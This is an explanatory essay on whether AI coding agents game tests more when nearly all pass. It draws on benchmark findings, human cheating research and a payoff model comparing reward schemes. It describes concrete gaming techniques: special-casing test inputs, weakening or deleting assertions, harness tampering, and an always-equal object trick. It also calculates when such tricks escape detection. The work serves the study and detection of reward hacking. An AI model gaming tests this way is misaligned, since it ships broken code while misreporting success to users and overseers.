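# Do AI coding agents game tests more when nearly all tests pass?

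## What would it mean for an agent to game tests more when nearly all pass?

An AI coding agent is a language model that can use tools to read files, change them and run commands on a computer. Given a programming task, it works largely unattended. Much of the evidence that its code works comes from automated tests, and agents sometimes make those tests pass without doing the work the tests are meant to check. Researchers usually classify this as reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while missing its purpose. Current agents still do it. *CheatBench* (2026) compared nine of them and found overall cheating rates from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7, though those figures cover several kinds of cheating, not only gaming tests.

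People tend to cheat more when they fall just short of a target, as an agent does when 39 of its 40 tests pass. The question of whether agents do the same is hard to state precisely, because runs that come close to passing usually differ from other runs in other ways too.

### The loop and the suite

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The program sends the model a prompt containing the task. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating until the model sends a final message. One complete attempt at a task is a run (papers also say trajectory or transcript), and each pass through the loop is a step. A run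 can have hundreds of steps. Because every output is added to the prompt, the prompt at step 30 includes the model's earlier failures, unless the program has condensed it to save space.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence for the request "fix the failing tests": the agent runs the test suite, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. If a test still fails, the agent can repeat these steps.

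A test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program and checks the result with an assertion, a statement that must be true for the test to pass. A suite is a project's collection of tests, and the test harness is the program that runs the suite and reports or scores the results. (Bolin and Anthropic also use "harness" to mean the software around the model.) The specification describes in words what the program should do, and the tests check only a sample of it.

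Evaluators keep some tests back because of that gap between specification and sample. The agent can run the visible tests and usually read them, but it never sees the held-out tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 programming tasks with both kinds. In each task, the visible tests check features one at a time and the held-out tests combine the same features. Code that meets the specification should pass both. Agents scored close to full marks on the visible suites but did much worse on many of the held-out ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was actually a table of memorised test inputs.

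### Gaming one small function

Suppose a specification asks for a function that returns the number of days in any month of the Gregorian calendar. The agent writes this, and the suite has four tests:

```python
def days_in_month(year, month):
    if month == 2:
        return 29 if year % 4 == 0 else 28
    return 30 if month in (4, 6, 9, 11) else 31

assert days_in_month(2023, 1) == 31
assert days_in_month(2023, 4) == 30
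assert days_in_month(2024, 2) == 29
assert days_in_month(1900, 2) == 28   # fails: returns 29
```

Three tests pass. The fourth fails because the code treats 1900 as a leap year, but a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The honest fix is to add that rule.

The agent could instead add a line that returns 28 whenever the year is 1900 and the month is February. This is special-casing, code that checks for a test's inputs and returns the expected output without computing it. All four tests now pass, but the function still gives February 2100 a 29th day, which a held-out test on 2100 would expose. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, includes a check for special-casing that collects the literal values in the agent's change, finds which ones also occur in the tests, and then slightly alters the suspicious input. Many matches are harmless, such as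 a zero or an empty string, so someone has to look at each one.

In test editing, the agent changes the test rather than the function. It can weaken the last assertion to accept either 28 or 29, mark the test to be skipped, or delete it. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) includes a real case of weakening. A test of a river-depth function required a ValueError with a message naming the missing inputs. The code instead failed later, with an incidental TypeError from subtracting one missing value from another. The agent changed the test to require the TypeError, and the final suite had 59 passing tests.

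The agent can also leave the function and tests unchanged and alter the harness, for instance by adding a line of configuration that excludes the fourth test. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, describes a detector for this harness tampering that looks for changes to how the test runner selects tests, collects them or evaluates assertions. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) also lists altered timeouts and retries as signs of tampering.

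Some gaming is more inventive. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents tasks whose tests contradict the specification or each other. On one task, GPT-5 wrapped an error code in an object that compares as equal to any string, so two contradictory assertions both passed.

### When the test is wrong

If the fourth assertion in the example instead required 29 days in February 1900, a correct function would fail the test, and an agent that changed the 29 to 28 would be repairing the suite. An agent with the faulty function above, facing the original test, could change the 28 to 29. Both edits change one number in one assertion and produce a full pass, so only the specification can show which one is a repair.

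Faulty tests occur in practice. *The Verification Horizon* shows one with a typo in its expected output, which makes working code fail. An edited test file is also not suspicious in itself. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 23% of coding agents' commits (saved sets of changes) add or modify test files, compared with 13% of other commits. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), agents edited test files at 445 of 504 stages of work because the task asked for new tests. A narrower screen, which looked for added skip markers among other things, found nothing.

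*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) shows how much the definition affects the count. Gomez gave eight models nine problems with known defects in the checker or the test data, under four sets of conditions. In 95 runs, the agent modified the test files. Independent validators found that the submitted solution was correct in 70 of those runs. In another 10, the solution was wrong but the altered checker passed it. The remaining 15 were either wrong without being recorded as passing or impossible to judge. Gomez counts all 95 as reward hacking because the study defines it by the act of editing, whereas a definition based on the result would count 10.

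For the near-miss question, the most useful definition of gaming is making tests pass in a way that breaks the specification or the instructions. In one ImpossibleBench run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found an incorrect assertion, reversed it, and left a comment giving a sensible reason. The edit improved the test, but it counts as gaming because the model had been instructed not to modify the tests and to stop if it found a flawed one. Without those instructions, the same edit would have been a repair.

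### What is supposed to rise

If a suite has n tests and k remaining failures at a given step, the pass fraction is (n − k)/n. Within one suite, the pass fraction rises as k falls, but the same k can give different pass fractions in suites of different sizes. For example, one remaining failure means a pass fraction of 75% with four tests and 97.5% with forty. Comparing different values of k therefore requires suites of the same size, or the comparison will mix up the number of remaining failures with the pass fraction.

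The quantity of interest is the gaming rate per step: the chance that an agent which has not yet gamed does so at its next step. Statisticians call this a hazard rate. In symbols,

$$h(k) = \Pr(\text{games at step } t+1 \mid \text{no gaming up to step } t,\; k_t = k).$$

Counting gamed runs would be misleading, because an agent may spend far longer on the last failing test than on the first twenty. If an agent games tests at a constant rate of 2% per step, it has about a 6% chance of gaming in three steps with 20 tests failing (k = 20) and about a 26% chance in fifteen steps with one test failing (k = 1).

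Step-by-step labelling is feasible. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) used a language model to judge whether each of the 166 code-writing tool calls in 42 runs was a hack. Counting only edits makes sense, since an agent cannot game a test by reading a file. But the agent had hacked in all 42 runs. Calculating a rate also requires the steps from runs in which the agent did not hack, and the value of k at each step.

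The near-miss gradient is the hypothesis that, for the same task, agent and history, h(k) rises as k falls towards zero. In a suite of 40 tests, for example, h(1) should exceed h(5), which should exceed h(20). "The same history" means the same number of failed attempts, the same budget left and the same information read, apart from the test results that determine k. The remaining tests should also be comparable in difficulty and equally sound. The hypothesis is about how h(k) changes with k, so an agent that almost never games could still show a gradient, while one that games in half its runs might not.

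There are at least three rivals.

- Gaming follows accumulated failures, the number of failed attempts so far in the run, whatever the pass fraction.
- It follows the hardness or faultiness of the tests that are left.
- The rate does not depend on k, or on anything that changes along with k.

The first rival has some support. Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks from 33% to 38%, and they suggest that models may be more inclined to cheat after legitimate attempts fail. They compared whole runs under two set-ups, so the result does not show at which value of k the extra cheating began. *TestJack* treats repeated failed runs followed by a sudden, minimal special-case edit as only supporting evidence of intent. That sequence would also fit a near-miss gradient if the failed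 runs had brought k down to one or two.

On the second rival explanation, Gomez reports that hacking was close to absent on nine control problems with sound checkers. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) shows how easily this explanation and the near-miss gradient coincide. Its agents received problems in which one expected value in the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed one test. An honest agent either submitted its solution despite the failure or stopped and reported the fault, while a cheating agent wrote, for example, code that returned the wrong answer the test required. An agent that solves such a problem correctly reaches k = 1 with only the faulty test still failing, so both hypotheses predict gaming at that point.

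### One run, forty tests

Suppose a calendar library has a suite of 40 tests, including the four on month lengths. This is an ordinary size, since the visible suites in SpecBench average 59. The agent's first version fails 20 tests. After three more attempts, 5 tests still fail, and after another five, only the test on February 1900 does. If an attempt counts as failed when any test fails, the agent has made one failed attempt at the first point, four at the second and nine at the third.

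| What drives gaming | k = 20, pass fraction 50% | k = 5, pass fraction 87.5% | k = 1, pass fraction 97.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss gradient | Lowest rate | Higher | Highest |
| Accumulated failures | Lowest rate (1 failed attempt) | Higher (4) | Highest (9) |
| Hard or faulty tests | Low if most failures have easy, honest fixes | Depends on which five are left | High if the last test is wrong or very hard; low if the code only lacks the century rule |
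| No dependence on k | Same rate | Same rate | Same rate |

The first two rows are the same, so you couldn't tell them apart from logs of this run, or even of a thousand like it. The third row can look the same too. If the 1900 test is wrong, it is one of 20 failures at the start, then one of 5, then the only one. At first the agent has other failures it can fix honestly, but by the end it has none left.

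Comparing different runs would help distinguish the hypotheses. The accumulated-failures account predicts a high gaming rate for an agent that stays at 20 failures for nine attempts and a low rate for one that gets down to one failure on its second attempt. The near-miss gradient predicts the opposite. A setback within a run would also help. Suppose the tenth attempt adds the century rule correctly but breaks the code for week numbers, and k goes from 1 back up to 5. The near-miss gradient predicts that the gaming rate drops, while the accumulated-failures account predicts that it keeps rising because the agent has failed again. If hardness matters, the effect depends on how difficult the week-number bug is to fix. If k is irrelevant, the gaming rate doesn't change.

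## Do people cheat more when they just miss a target?

People often do cheat more when they just miss a target, but the best-known experiment is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. Dice games and a large set of school exams provide better evidence for a narrower claim, that people cheat more when a small lie is enough.

### One word short

In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) gave 154 undergraduates a word game. In each of seven rounds, the students had one minute to make words from seven letters. The experimenters told 57 of them to do their best. They gave another 44 a goal of nine words per round, which matched the 90th percentile of a pilot group. The remaining 53 had the same goal and earned $2 for each round in which they met it.

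The students then checked their own work, with Scrabble dictionaries and plenty of time. For each round, they ticked a box to say whether they had made nine or more valid words. Students in the paid group had started with 14 one-dollar bills in an envelope, and they returned whatever they had not earned. The experimenters left the room, and the students put their word lists and answer sheets in separate sealed boxes, so a lie seemed impossible to detect. But a final round had used different letters for each student, which let the researchers match the lists to the claims without learning anyone's name.

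Most students made no false claims. The share who made at least one was 10.5% among those told to do their best, 22.7% among those given a goal, and 30.2% among those given a goal and paid for reaching it. The difference between the two groups with goals was not statistically significant.

To study near misses, the researchers looked at students with goals who falsely claimed success in some rounds and admitted failure in others. These students averaged 7.46 valid words in the rounds they lied about and 5.00 in the rounds they reported honestly. The researchers also counted false claims in rounds with exactly eight valid words, one short of the goal. The last column of the table below is approximate because it combines other figures from the paper.

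| Group | False claims with eight valid words | False claims with seven or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 4 of 27 (14.8%) | about 5 of 324 (1.5%) |
| Goal of nine | 10 of 29 (34.5%) | about 4 of 239 (1.7%) |
| Goal of nine, paid | 16 of 33 (48.5%) | about 20 of 248 (8%) |

False claims are far more common at eight words in both groups with goals. But they are also about ten times as common at eight words in the do-your-best group, which had no goal to miss. Honest mistakes could explain that. If a student lists nine words and overlooks that one breaks the rules, the student has eight valid words but honestly claims nine. A student with five valid words would have to make four such mistakes to claim nine. Honest mistakes therefore produce false claims mostly just below the cutoff, where a near-miss effect would also appear.

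Schweitzer and colleagues checked for carelessness. Careless students should sometimes report missing the goal after meeting it. In the groups with goals, false claims of success were significantly more frequent than false claims of failure, while in the do-your-best group the two rates were about equal. So at least some of the students with goals were lying. But the check covers all rounds together, so it doesn't show how much of the jump at eight words comes from lying. If 14.8% is roughly the rate of honest error at eight words, about 20 percentage points remain unexplained for the goal group and 34 for the paid group. These effects are large, but each rests on about 30 cases. Some of the remainder may be wishful checking, since a student who wants a ninth word has a reason to accept a doubtful one.

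Another problem is that nobody assigned the students their distance from the goal. Some sets of letters were much easier than others. More than half of the paid group made nine words in the fifth round, but fewer than 6% did in the seventh. Students were therefore more likely to come close in rounds where success was common and a claim of nine was easy to believe. Comparing the same student's rounds removes differences in honesty between students, but not this difference between rounds. It also leaves out 4 of the 26 students with goals who made false claims, because those four lied about every round they missed, however far short they fell.

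### Why a narrow miss might tempt people

Schweitzer and colleagues had predicted this result for two reasons. People find a small lie easier to justify to themselves than a large one. They also find a narrow miss more painful, because they can easily imagine having succeeded. A traveller who misses a flight by two minutes, for example, dwells more on how they might have caught it than one who misses it by two hours. Both reasons predict more lying at eight words than at five, and the experiment measured neither justification nor disappointment, so the result doesn't favor either explanation over the other.

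Cadsby, Song and Tapon, in *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, show that the first reason would be enough. In their model, a worker produces q units and receives a bonus B only if the reported output reaches a target t. A worker who has fallen short must invent t − q units to get the bonus. If U(B) is the value of the bonus to the worker and G is the guilt caused by a lie of a given size, the worker cheats when

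$$U(B) > G(t - q).$$

The bonus is the same however large the shortfall, and guilt never falls as the lie gets bigger, so a given worker is more likely to cheat when q is close to t. This follows even though the model doesn't include disappointment.

The prediction depends on there being a cutoff. If the employer pays for each unit instead, a false unit brings in extra money whether the worker really made two or eight, so there is no special reason to cheat at eight. The prediction also depends on guilt increasing with the size of the lie. A person who thinks all lies are equally bad would be as willing to cheat after making two units as after making eight.

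Cadsby and colleagues tested the model with a similar anagram game. Canadian HR Reporter's *Fair base salary and audits can decrease likelihood of fraud* reports that 46% of participants exaggerated when they had a target of nine words, compared with 25% when each word earned money and 26% when the top performers won a prize. The study also replicated the finding that people cheat more the closer they come to the target. But it shares the original's main weakness, because participants' own performance again determined how close they came. Song told SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, that the researchers only "speculate" about the pain of a narrow miss.

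### Letting chance set the distance

When people report die rolls, neither skill nor miscounting can explain high numbers. In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2012) had people roll a die in private and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. They estimate that 39% were fully honest and about 20% lied as much as they could. Many others lied, but by less than they could have. This suggests that people are reluctant to tell big lies, but bigger lies also earned more money in this game, so some people may have held back because a large payout looks suspicious.

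Hilbig and Hessler (2013), in *What lies beneath*, separated the size of the lie from the size of the payment. Their 765 participants played a version of the game in which one number won. The losing rolls are on average 1.8 away from the winning number if it is 3 or 4, and 3 away if it is 1 or 6. An honest player's chance of winning is always one in six. *May the odds — or your personality — be in your favor* (Schild, Moshagen and colleagues, 2020) reports that people in the 2013 study cheated more when the winning number was 3 or 4. This is the clearest evidence that the distance between the truth and the necessary lie affects cheating. It doesn't settle why, since rolling a 5 when 6 wins might also feel like a near miss.

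In most other tasks, unlike this one, an easier target both makes an honest success more likely and reduces the average lie needed, so it is hard to know which of the two affects cheating. Schild and colleagues studied this in three experiments with 5,297 people. In the first two, participants flipped a coin 15 times and won money if they reported enough heads. The first experiment used eight thresholds, and dishonesty did not differ significantly between them. The second was larger and compared two of those thresholds. An estimated 25% of people were dishonest when an honest player had a 1.8% chance of winning, compared with 53% when the chance was 70%.

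The third experiment removed near misses. Participants saw either two or fifty random strings of letters and wrote one down. The computer then displayed one of the strings, and participants won if they said it matched theirs. No wrong string was closer to matching than any other, yet the estimated share of dishonest people doubled, from 20% with fifty strings to 40% with two. (The estimate compares reported wins with expected wins. If 70% of people report a win when only half should have won, about 40% of the losers must have lied.) People evidently lie more readily when the success they claim would have been likely anyway. A student with eight words in an easy round is close to the goal and also likely to have reached it honestly, so the anagram results may partly reflect this effect.

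Schild and colleagues describe earlier reviews with conflicting results on whether people cheat more when they are more likely to succeed honestly. A reanalysis of 81 studies with 36,668 participants found that they do. Another review, of 16 studies with 5,002 participants, found no consistent relationship, but the chance of honest success in those studies never exceeded 50%.

In a master's thesis, *Goal-setting and Unethical Behavior*, Nishioka (2018) randomly assigned how close participants came to a goal. In the first study, 121 students played the manager of a toy factory with a target of 100 boxes. They thought their decisions determined the output, but the experimenter had fixed it at either 95.5 or 75 boxes. The students watched a graph of production rise, then reported the final number from memory on a slider. Those who had just missed the target did not exaggerate significantly more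 than those who had missed it by a lot (p = 0.07), so the study did not replicate the near-miss effect.

Students exaggerated more when production had grown steadily (by 3.28 boxes on average) than when it had slowed towards the end (0.50 boxes). The group with both a narrow miss and steady growth exaggerated most, and it was the only group whose average exaggeration was clearly above zero. Nishioka suggests that people who slow down stop expecting to reach the goal, so when they narrowly miss it, they don't feel they almost reached it. Nishioka claims only "some support" for this account from this study and a second one with 281 students.

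This failed replication should not be given too much weight. Nishioka measured how many boxes people added, whereas Schweitzer and colleagues measured whether people claimed to have met the goal. Someone at 75 boxes who lies to reach 100 adds 25, while someone at 95.5 adds only 4.5, so more people could lie after a narrow miss without raising the average exaggeration. Participants in the first study also earned nothing for reaching the target. Still, it is one of the few experiments to randomly assign the distance from a goal, and its result for distance alone was inconclusive.

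### The missing scores below 65

High-school students in New York take exams called the Regents, scored from 0 to 100. In the 2000s, students needed at least 65 on each core exam for the standard diploma and 55 for a lower one, though the state was phasing that option out. Teachers marked the exams of students at their own school. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (2019), Dee, Dobbie and colleagues analysed 1.6 million core exams from 2004 to 2010.

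Dee and colleagues could not see individual teachers changing marks, so they looked for bunching, an unnaturally high number of results at a cutoff. If nobody interferes, the number of students should change smoothly from one score to the next. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the scores away from the cutoffs and used it to estimate how many exams should have fallen near them. Suppose the cutoff is 65 and the curve predicts 1,000 exams at each score from 60 to 65, but graders recorded 600 at each score from 60 to 64 and 3,000 at 65. Then 2,000 exams are missing below the cutoff and there are 2,000 extra at it, which suggests that graders moved about 2,000 exams up.

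By this method's estimate, teachers inflated 43.9% of the scores near the cutoffs, where a small change could turn a fail into a pass. These inflated scores made up about 6% of all exams.

Changes to the marking rules confirm that graders were responsible. In June 2010, schools inflated between 62% and 73% of scores in the range around 65. In 2011, the state banned schools from re-scoring exams that had narrowly missed a passing score, and the rate fell to between 13% and 17%. The next year, some schools sent their exams to central sites, where teachers from other schools marked them. Inflation there fell to 0.4%, statistically indistinguishable from zero, while schools that still marked their own exams stayed at about 12%. By 2013, all schools used central marking, and the bunching disappeared.

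The method works because students could not deliberately stop at 65. Only graders had the charts that converted raw points into final scores, and Dee and colleagues counted only each student's first attempt. But a coding agent can see its test results and keep working until every test passes, so a concentration of runs at a full pass is normal and wouldn't show that the agents had gamed the tests.

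In the Regents data, being closer to passing also mattered less than the overall pattern suggests. In maths and science, graders could usually find a few points of partial credit, and the missing exams were spread evenly from 60 to 64, so a student on 60 was about as likely to get help as one on 64. In English, one extra point on an essay typically raised the final score by four, so a student on 61 to 64 needed one change but a student on 60 needed two. Graders seem to have been less willing to make two changes than one, so the number of changes apparently mattered more to them than the number of points missing.

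Some of the pattern may reflect opportunity as well as temptation. Until 2011, schools had to mark maths and science exams a second time if they had scored between 60 and 64, which gave graders another look at the exams that a small change could turn into passes. The bunching method also cannot detect generous marking that raises all scores equally, because that leaves the curve smooth.

These teachers had not missed a target themselves, so disappointment at a near miss cannot explain the inflation, although sympathy for a student who almost passed might have a similar effect. They seem to have been helping their students rather than chasing a reward. Dee and colleagues suggest that they wanted to spare students the consequences of barely failing. A trial that linked exam results to staff bonuses produced no extra inflation. The rate was 41.3% in schools offering the bonus and 44.2% in schools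 without it. Pressure from official school ratings made no difference either.

### What a test suite has in common with these cases

Many projects accept a change only when every test passes. This creates a sharp cutoff, because passing 39 of 40 tests counts as failure. Whether this cutoff affects an agent's behavior depends partly on how its developers rewarded it in training.

An agent that nearly passes may also need only a small lie, at least for some kinds of gaming. With one failing test, it can special-case a single input or weaken a single assertion. With twenty, it may need twenty such changes, much as a grader of the English exam needed two changes to rescue a score of 60. Harness tampering is different because one line of configuration can hide one failing test or all twenty. If the number of changes needed limits cheating, as the Regents results suggest, being close to passing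 should have little effect on tampering. If the size of the lie limits cheating, as in Hilbig and Hessler's dice game, agents could still tamper more when nearly all tests pass, because hiding one failure is a much smaller lie than hiding twenty.

Findings about how people feel after a near miss are harder to apply to AI agents. An agent that sees 39 passes and one failure has the same information a person would use to recognize a near miss, but human studies can't establish whether a language model has anything that works like disappointment or guilt. Even in people, the role of disappointment in cheating after a near miss is mostly a guess.

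An agent with one failing test also usually has an honest option that these people lacked, which is to keep trying to fix the code. By the time the people could cheat, the minute was over, the die had landed or the student had handed in the exam, so they could reach the target only by lying. The closest match to the human cases is an agent that has run out of attempts, or one whose last failing test no honest solution can pass.

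## Why might nearness to passing matter to an agent?

A full pass can matter to a coding agent because of how its developers trained it. Many coding agents go through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. When the scores come from tests, the scoring rule determines how much the score rises when the last failing test passes. An all-or-nothing reward gives credit only if every test passes, so an attempt that passes 39 of 40 tests gets the same score as one that passes none. A partial-credit reward is proportional to the share of tests passed, so passing 39 of 40 gets 97.5% of the maximum.

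### Which rewards do developers use?

*CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training procedure for agents that repair existing software. The agent receives a bug report and a copy of the project, including its existing tests. A separate program scores the final version, partly with held-out tests. In the paper's experiments, the model made eight attempts at each task. The training algorithm compared each attempt's reward with the average of the other seven, then made attempts above that average more likely and those below it less likely.

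A model learns nothing from a group of eight attempts if they all earn the same reward. This happens often under an all-or-nothing reward, because on a hard task every attempt scores zero. Xu and colleagues found that only 47.9% of their groups produced any learning signal under that rule. They nevertheless call it the standard recipe for software engineering agents, and *Beyond Binary* (2026) describes whole-suite rewards as mainstream in code generation. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team reports training its agents on real software repairs, with a single pass-or-fail result from each task's test script as the reward.

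Partial credit is more common in work on short, self-contained programs. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists several training recipes from 2025 that use it. PRIME uses the share of tests passed as the reward, and Xiaomi's MiMo gives harder tests more weight. DELTA starts with partial credit and later switches to all-or-nothing rewards. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives rewards in stages. The reward is 0.2 for valid syntax, rises to 0.4 if the program runs without an error and to 0.6 if it prints any output, and the share of tests passed determines the remaining 0.4. In a suite of 40 tests, passing the last test therefore adds 0.01.

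Training with partial credit has not clearly worked better than all-or-nothing training, although it should be easier to learn from. Li and colleagues trained the same models under both rules and found no reliable gain from partial credit. One model, Qwen3-4B, solved 46.4% of test problems on a single try after all-or-nothing training and 44.2% after partial-credit training. For software repair, Xu and colleagues found that plain partial credit made performance collapse. Most tests in a real project check features that already work, so an agent that edits the code can lose more reward than it can gain. On average, agents lost 3.71 times as much reward by breaking something as they gained by making progress. Xu and colleagues' own method still gives partial credit, but it ignores tests that every attempt passes and gives more weight to tests that few attempts pass.

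An agent that repairs software is therefore more likely to have trained under the reward with the sharp cutoff, although the exact rewards behind most commercial agents aren't public. The same research shows that a high pass fraction may only reflect where the agent started. If 38 of a project's 40 tests pass before the repair begins, the agent starts at 95%.

### An illustrative payoff model

Suppose that k of a suite's 40 tests fail and a full pass earns a reward of 1. The agent could special-case every failing test. Let d be the chance that a check catches any one special case, and assume that one catch cancels the whole reward. Let c be the cost of writing each special case. Special-casing all k tests is then worth

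$$V(k) = (1-d)^k - ck.$$

Nobody has measured d or c for a real agent, so these numbers are only illustrative. If d = 0.1, a single special case has a 90% chance of going undetected, but the chance that all of them go undetected is 59% for five special cases and 12% for twenty. If c = 0.02, the total cost rises from 0.02 for one special case to 0.40 for twenty.

Harness tampering, by contrast, takes only one act. If a check catches it 40% of the time and the act itself reduces the payoff by 0.05, its expected payoff is 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55 at every k.

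| All-or-nothing reward | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special-case every failing test | 0.88 | 0.49 | −0.28 |
| Tamper with the harness once | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Stop and accept the failure | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these numbers, special-casing is worth more than tampering when four or fewer tests fail, and less than stopping when thirteen or more fail. If an agent's behavior followed these payoffs and it had no honest way to pass the tests, it would tamper when it was far from passing and special-case when it was close. The total amount of gaming might not change with k. Researchers would then find a steep near-miss gradient if they counted only special-casing, but might find none if they counted all kinds of gaming together.

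The steepness depends heavily on the assumption that a check catches each special case independently. If a reviewer instead reads the whole change and notices either all the special cases or none, the chance of escaping detection is 90% at any k, and only the effort of writing the special cases rises. Special-casing is then worth 0.88 at k = 1, 0.80 at k = 5 and 0.50 at k = 20, so tampering becomes the better choice only at eighteen or more failing tests. If the agent writes one lookup table for all the tests, like the memorised "compiler" in SpecBench, even the effort may hardly rise. Test editing can fit either pattern, since an agent can weaken assertions one at a time or delete a whole test file.

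Held-out tests also weaken the incentive, because an agent that special-cases the last visible failure may still fail a held-out test and get no reward. In the model, held-out tests have an effect like that of a high d. The k that the agent sees may also differ from the k that determines its reward.

### Partial credit can reverse the incentive

Under partial credit, each successful special case in a suite of 40 earns 1/40, or 0.025, however many other tests fail. If getting caught cancels only the credit for that test, each special case is worth 0.9 × 0.025 − 0.02 = 0.0025. This small gain is the same at k = 1 as at k = 20, so the payoffs give an agent no more reason to special-case when nearly all tests pass.

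Tampering is more attractive when more tests are failing, because it raises the score from the current pass fraction to 1 in one step. If getting caught cancels only this increase, tampering is worth 0.6 × k/40 − 0.05, where k is the number of failing tests. That is −0.035 with one failing test, 0.025 with five and 0.25 with twenty. If getting caught cancels the entire reward, tampering when nearly all tests pass is even less attractive. An agent with 39 passes would risk the 0.975 it already has to gain 0.025.

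Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) make the closest direct comparison of all-or-nothing and partial-credit rewards in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. The prompt named the function that would run the tests, and the model could replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. The all-or-nothing rule gave 3 points if all tests passed, and the partial-credit rule gave 3 points multiplied by the share of tests passed. Both rules added half a point for code that compiled. Hacking started slightly later under partial credit, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the models ended up hacking about equally often.

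This fits the payoff model, in which a single act of tampering can still earn a large reward under partial credit. But the experiment provides little evidence about special-casing or nearness to passing. The model wrote each program in a single reply without first seeing any test results, so it could not respond to k.

The training algorithm can also cancel some of the difference between all-or-nothing rewards and partial credit. Suppose seven of eight attempts honestly pass 39 of 40 tests, and the eighth special-cases the last test without detection. The gamed attempt scores 1 point more than the others under all-or-nothing rewards, but only 0.025 more under partial credit. However, GRPO, a common algorithm that Wong and colleagues used, divides each difference by the spread of rewards in the group. That spread is also 40 times smaller under partial credit, so the algorithm reinforces the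 gamed attempt almost equally in both cases. Groups of attempts are rarely this uniform, but Li and colleagues likewise note that this scaling can amplify small differences in partial credit when full passes are scarce. Switching to partial credit may therefore weaken the gradient less than it shrinks the raw difference in reward.

Partial credit can also create new ways to game a task early on. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) describes a system that gives 0.1 points for each expected progress message, such as one reporting that the data has loaded. A separate copy of the model adds the code that prints these messages, because the agent could otherwise learn to print them without doing the work.

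### What would honest work earn?

So far, the model has included only gaming and stopping, but the agent can also keep working honestly. If the last failing test is the one on February 1900, the agent only has to add the century rule. Suppose it succeeds 98% of the time and the effort subtracts 0.02 from the expected value. Honest work is then worth 0.96, more than the 0.88 for special-casing. If the last test is so hard that the agent has a 30% chance of passing it and the effort subtracts 0.10, honest work is worth only 0.20. If the test is wrong, honest work cannot produce a full pass, and any effort spent trying is wasted.

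Being close to passing also makes honest work more valuable. If the failing tests are easy, so that each has a 98% chance of being fixed and working on it reduces the payoff by 0.02, honest work is worth 0.96 with one failing test (k = 1), 0.80 with five and 0.27 with twenty. Given the values in the table, honest work is the best choice at one and five failures and tampering is best at twenty, which is the opposite of a near-miss gradient. In practice, one honest fix often makes several tests pass, so honest work may lose less value as k rises than this calculation suggests.

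Payoffs therefore make an agent more likely to game tests as it nears passing only if the last few tests are much harder to pass honestly than the earlier ones. This could easily happen, because an agent that fixes the easy failures first is left with the hard and faulty tests, and it loses nothing by saving special-casing until the end. The Qwen Team found that tasks no attempt had solved were much more often defective than tasks most attempts had solved. When the last tests are much harder, the payoff model and the hardness of those tests don't really compete as explanations, because the hardness is what makes gaming worthwhile.

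Code can also pass most of its tests and still be far from right. Li and colleagues describe a brute-force program that passed 84% of its tests before running out of time, and no small fix would have made it pass the rest. They studied 318 problems for which a model had produced both a program with a fixable mistake and one with a fundamentally wrong approach, as judged by another language model. In 116 of them, the best program with a wrong approach passed more tests than the best fixable one. An agent whose approach is wrong may have to rewrite its solution and break passing tests along the way, while adding a special case for a failing test takes only a line or two.

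Training results suggest that models game tests less when they can solve more problems honestly. In Wong and colleagues' experiments without a monitor, all ten training runs ended in hacking when the model could initially solve 20% of the problems, compared with six of ten when it could solve 49%. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) report in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* that shortcuts begin to beat honest attempts earliest on hard tasks, where correct solutions are scarce. Both findings concern the difficulty of whole tasks, not the number of tests still failing.

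### From payoffs to habits

These rewards exist during training. When a customer uses the finished agent, there is usually no reward to earn, and the agent may never calculate anything like V(k). The mathematical model describes, only incompletely, which behavior training tends to reinforce. In the easier version of Wong and colleagues' task, a successful hack earned 3.5 points, while honest attempts initially averaged about 2. Four of the ten runs still didn't end in hacking, and doubling the length of training hardly changed the results. Training can reinforce only behavior that the agent tries, and honest successes compete with hacks for that reinforcement.

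Training could still produce a near-miss gradient as a habit. Suppose a model tries special-casing equally often with one failing test and with twenty. Under the illustrative numbers, it escapes detection 90% of the time with one failing test and 12% of the time with twenty, so training rewards special-casing more than seven times as often when one test is left. The model might then learn to special-case whenever its prompt shows many passes and a single failure, and it could keep doing so after training even if gaming no longer brought any benefit.

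Lu and colleagues at Tencent provide evidence that training history affects whether a model hacks. They took a model that had already seen 3,000 examples of hacking and trained two versions of it further. For the first, the loopholes in the tests stayed open. For the second, an automated system repaired each loophole soon after the model exploited it, so exploiting it stopped earning a reward. On new tasks with open loopholes, the first version hacked in 83% of its attempts and the second in none.

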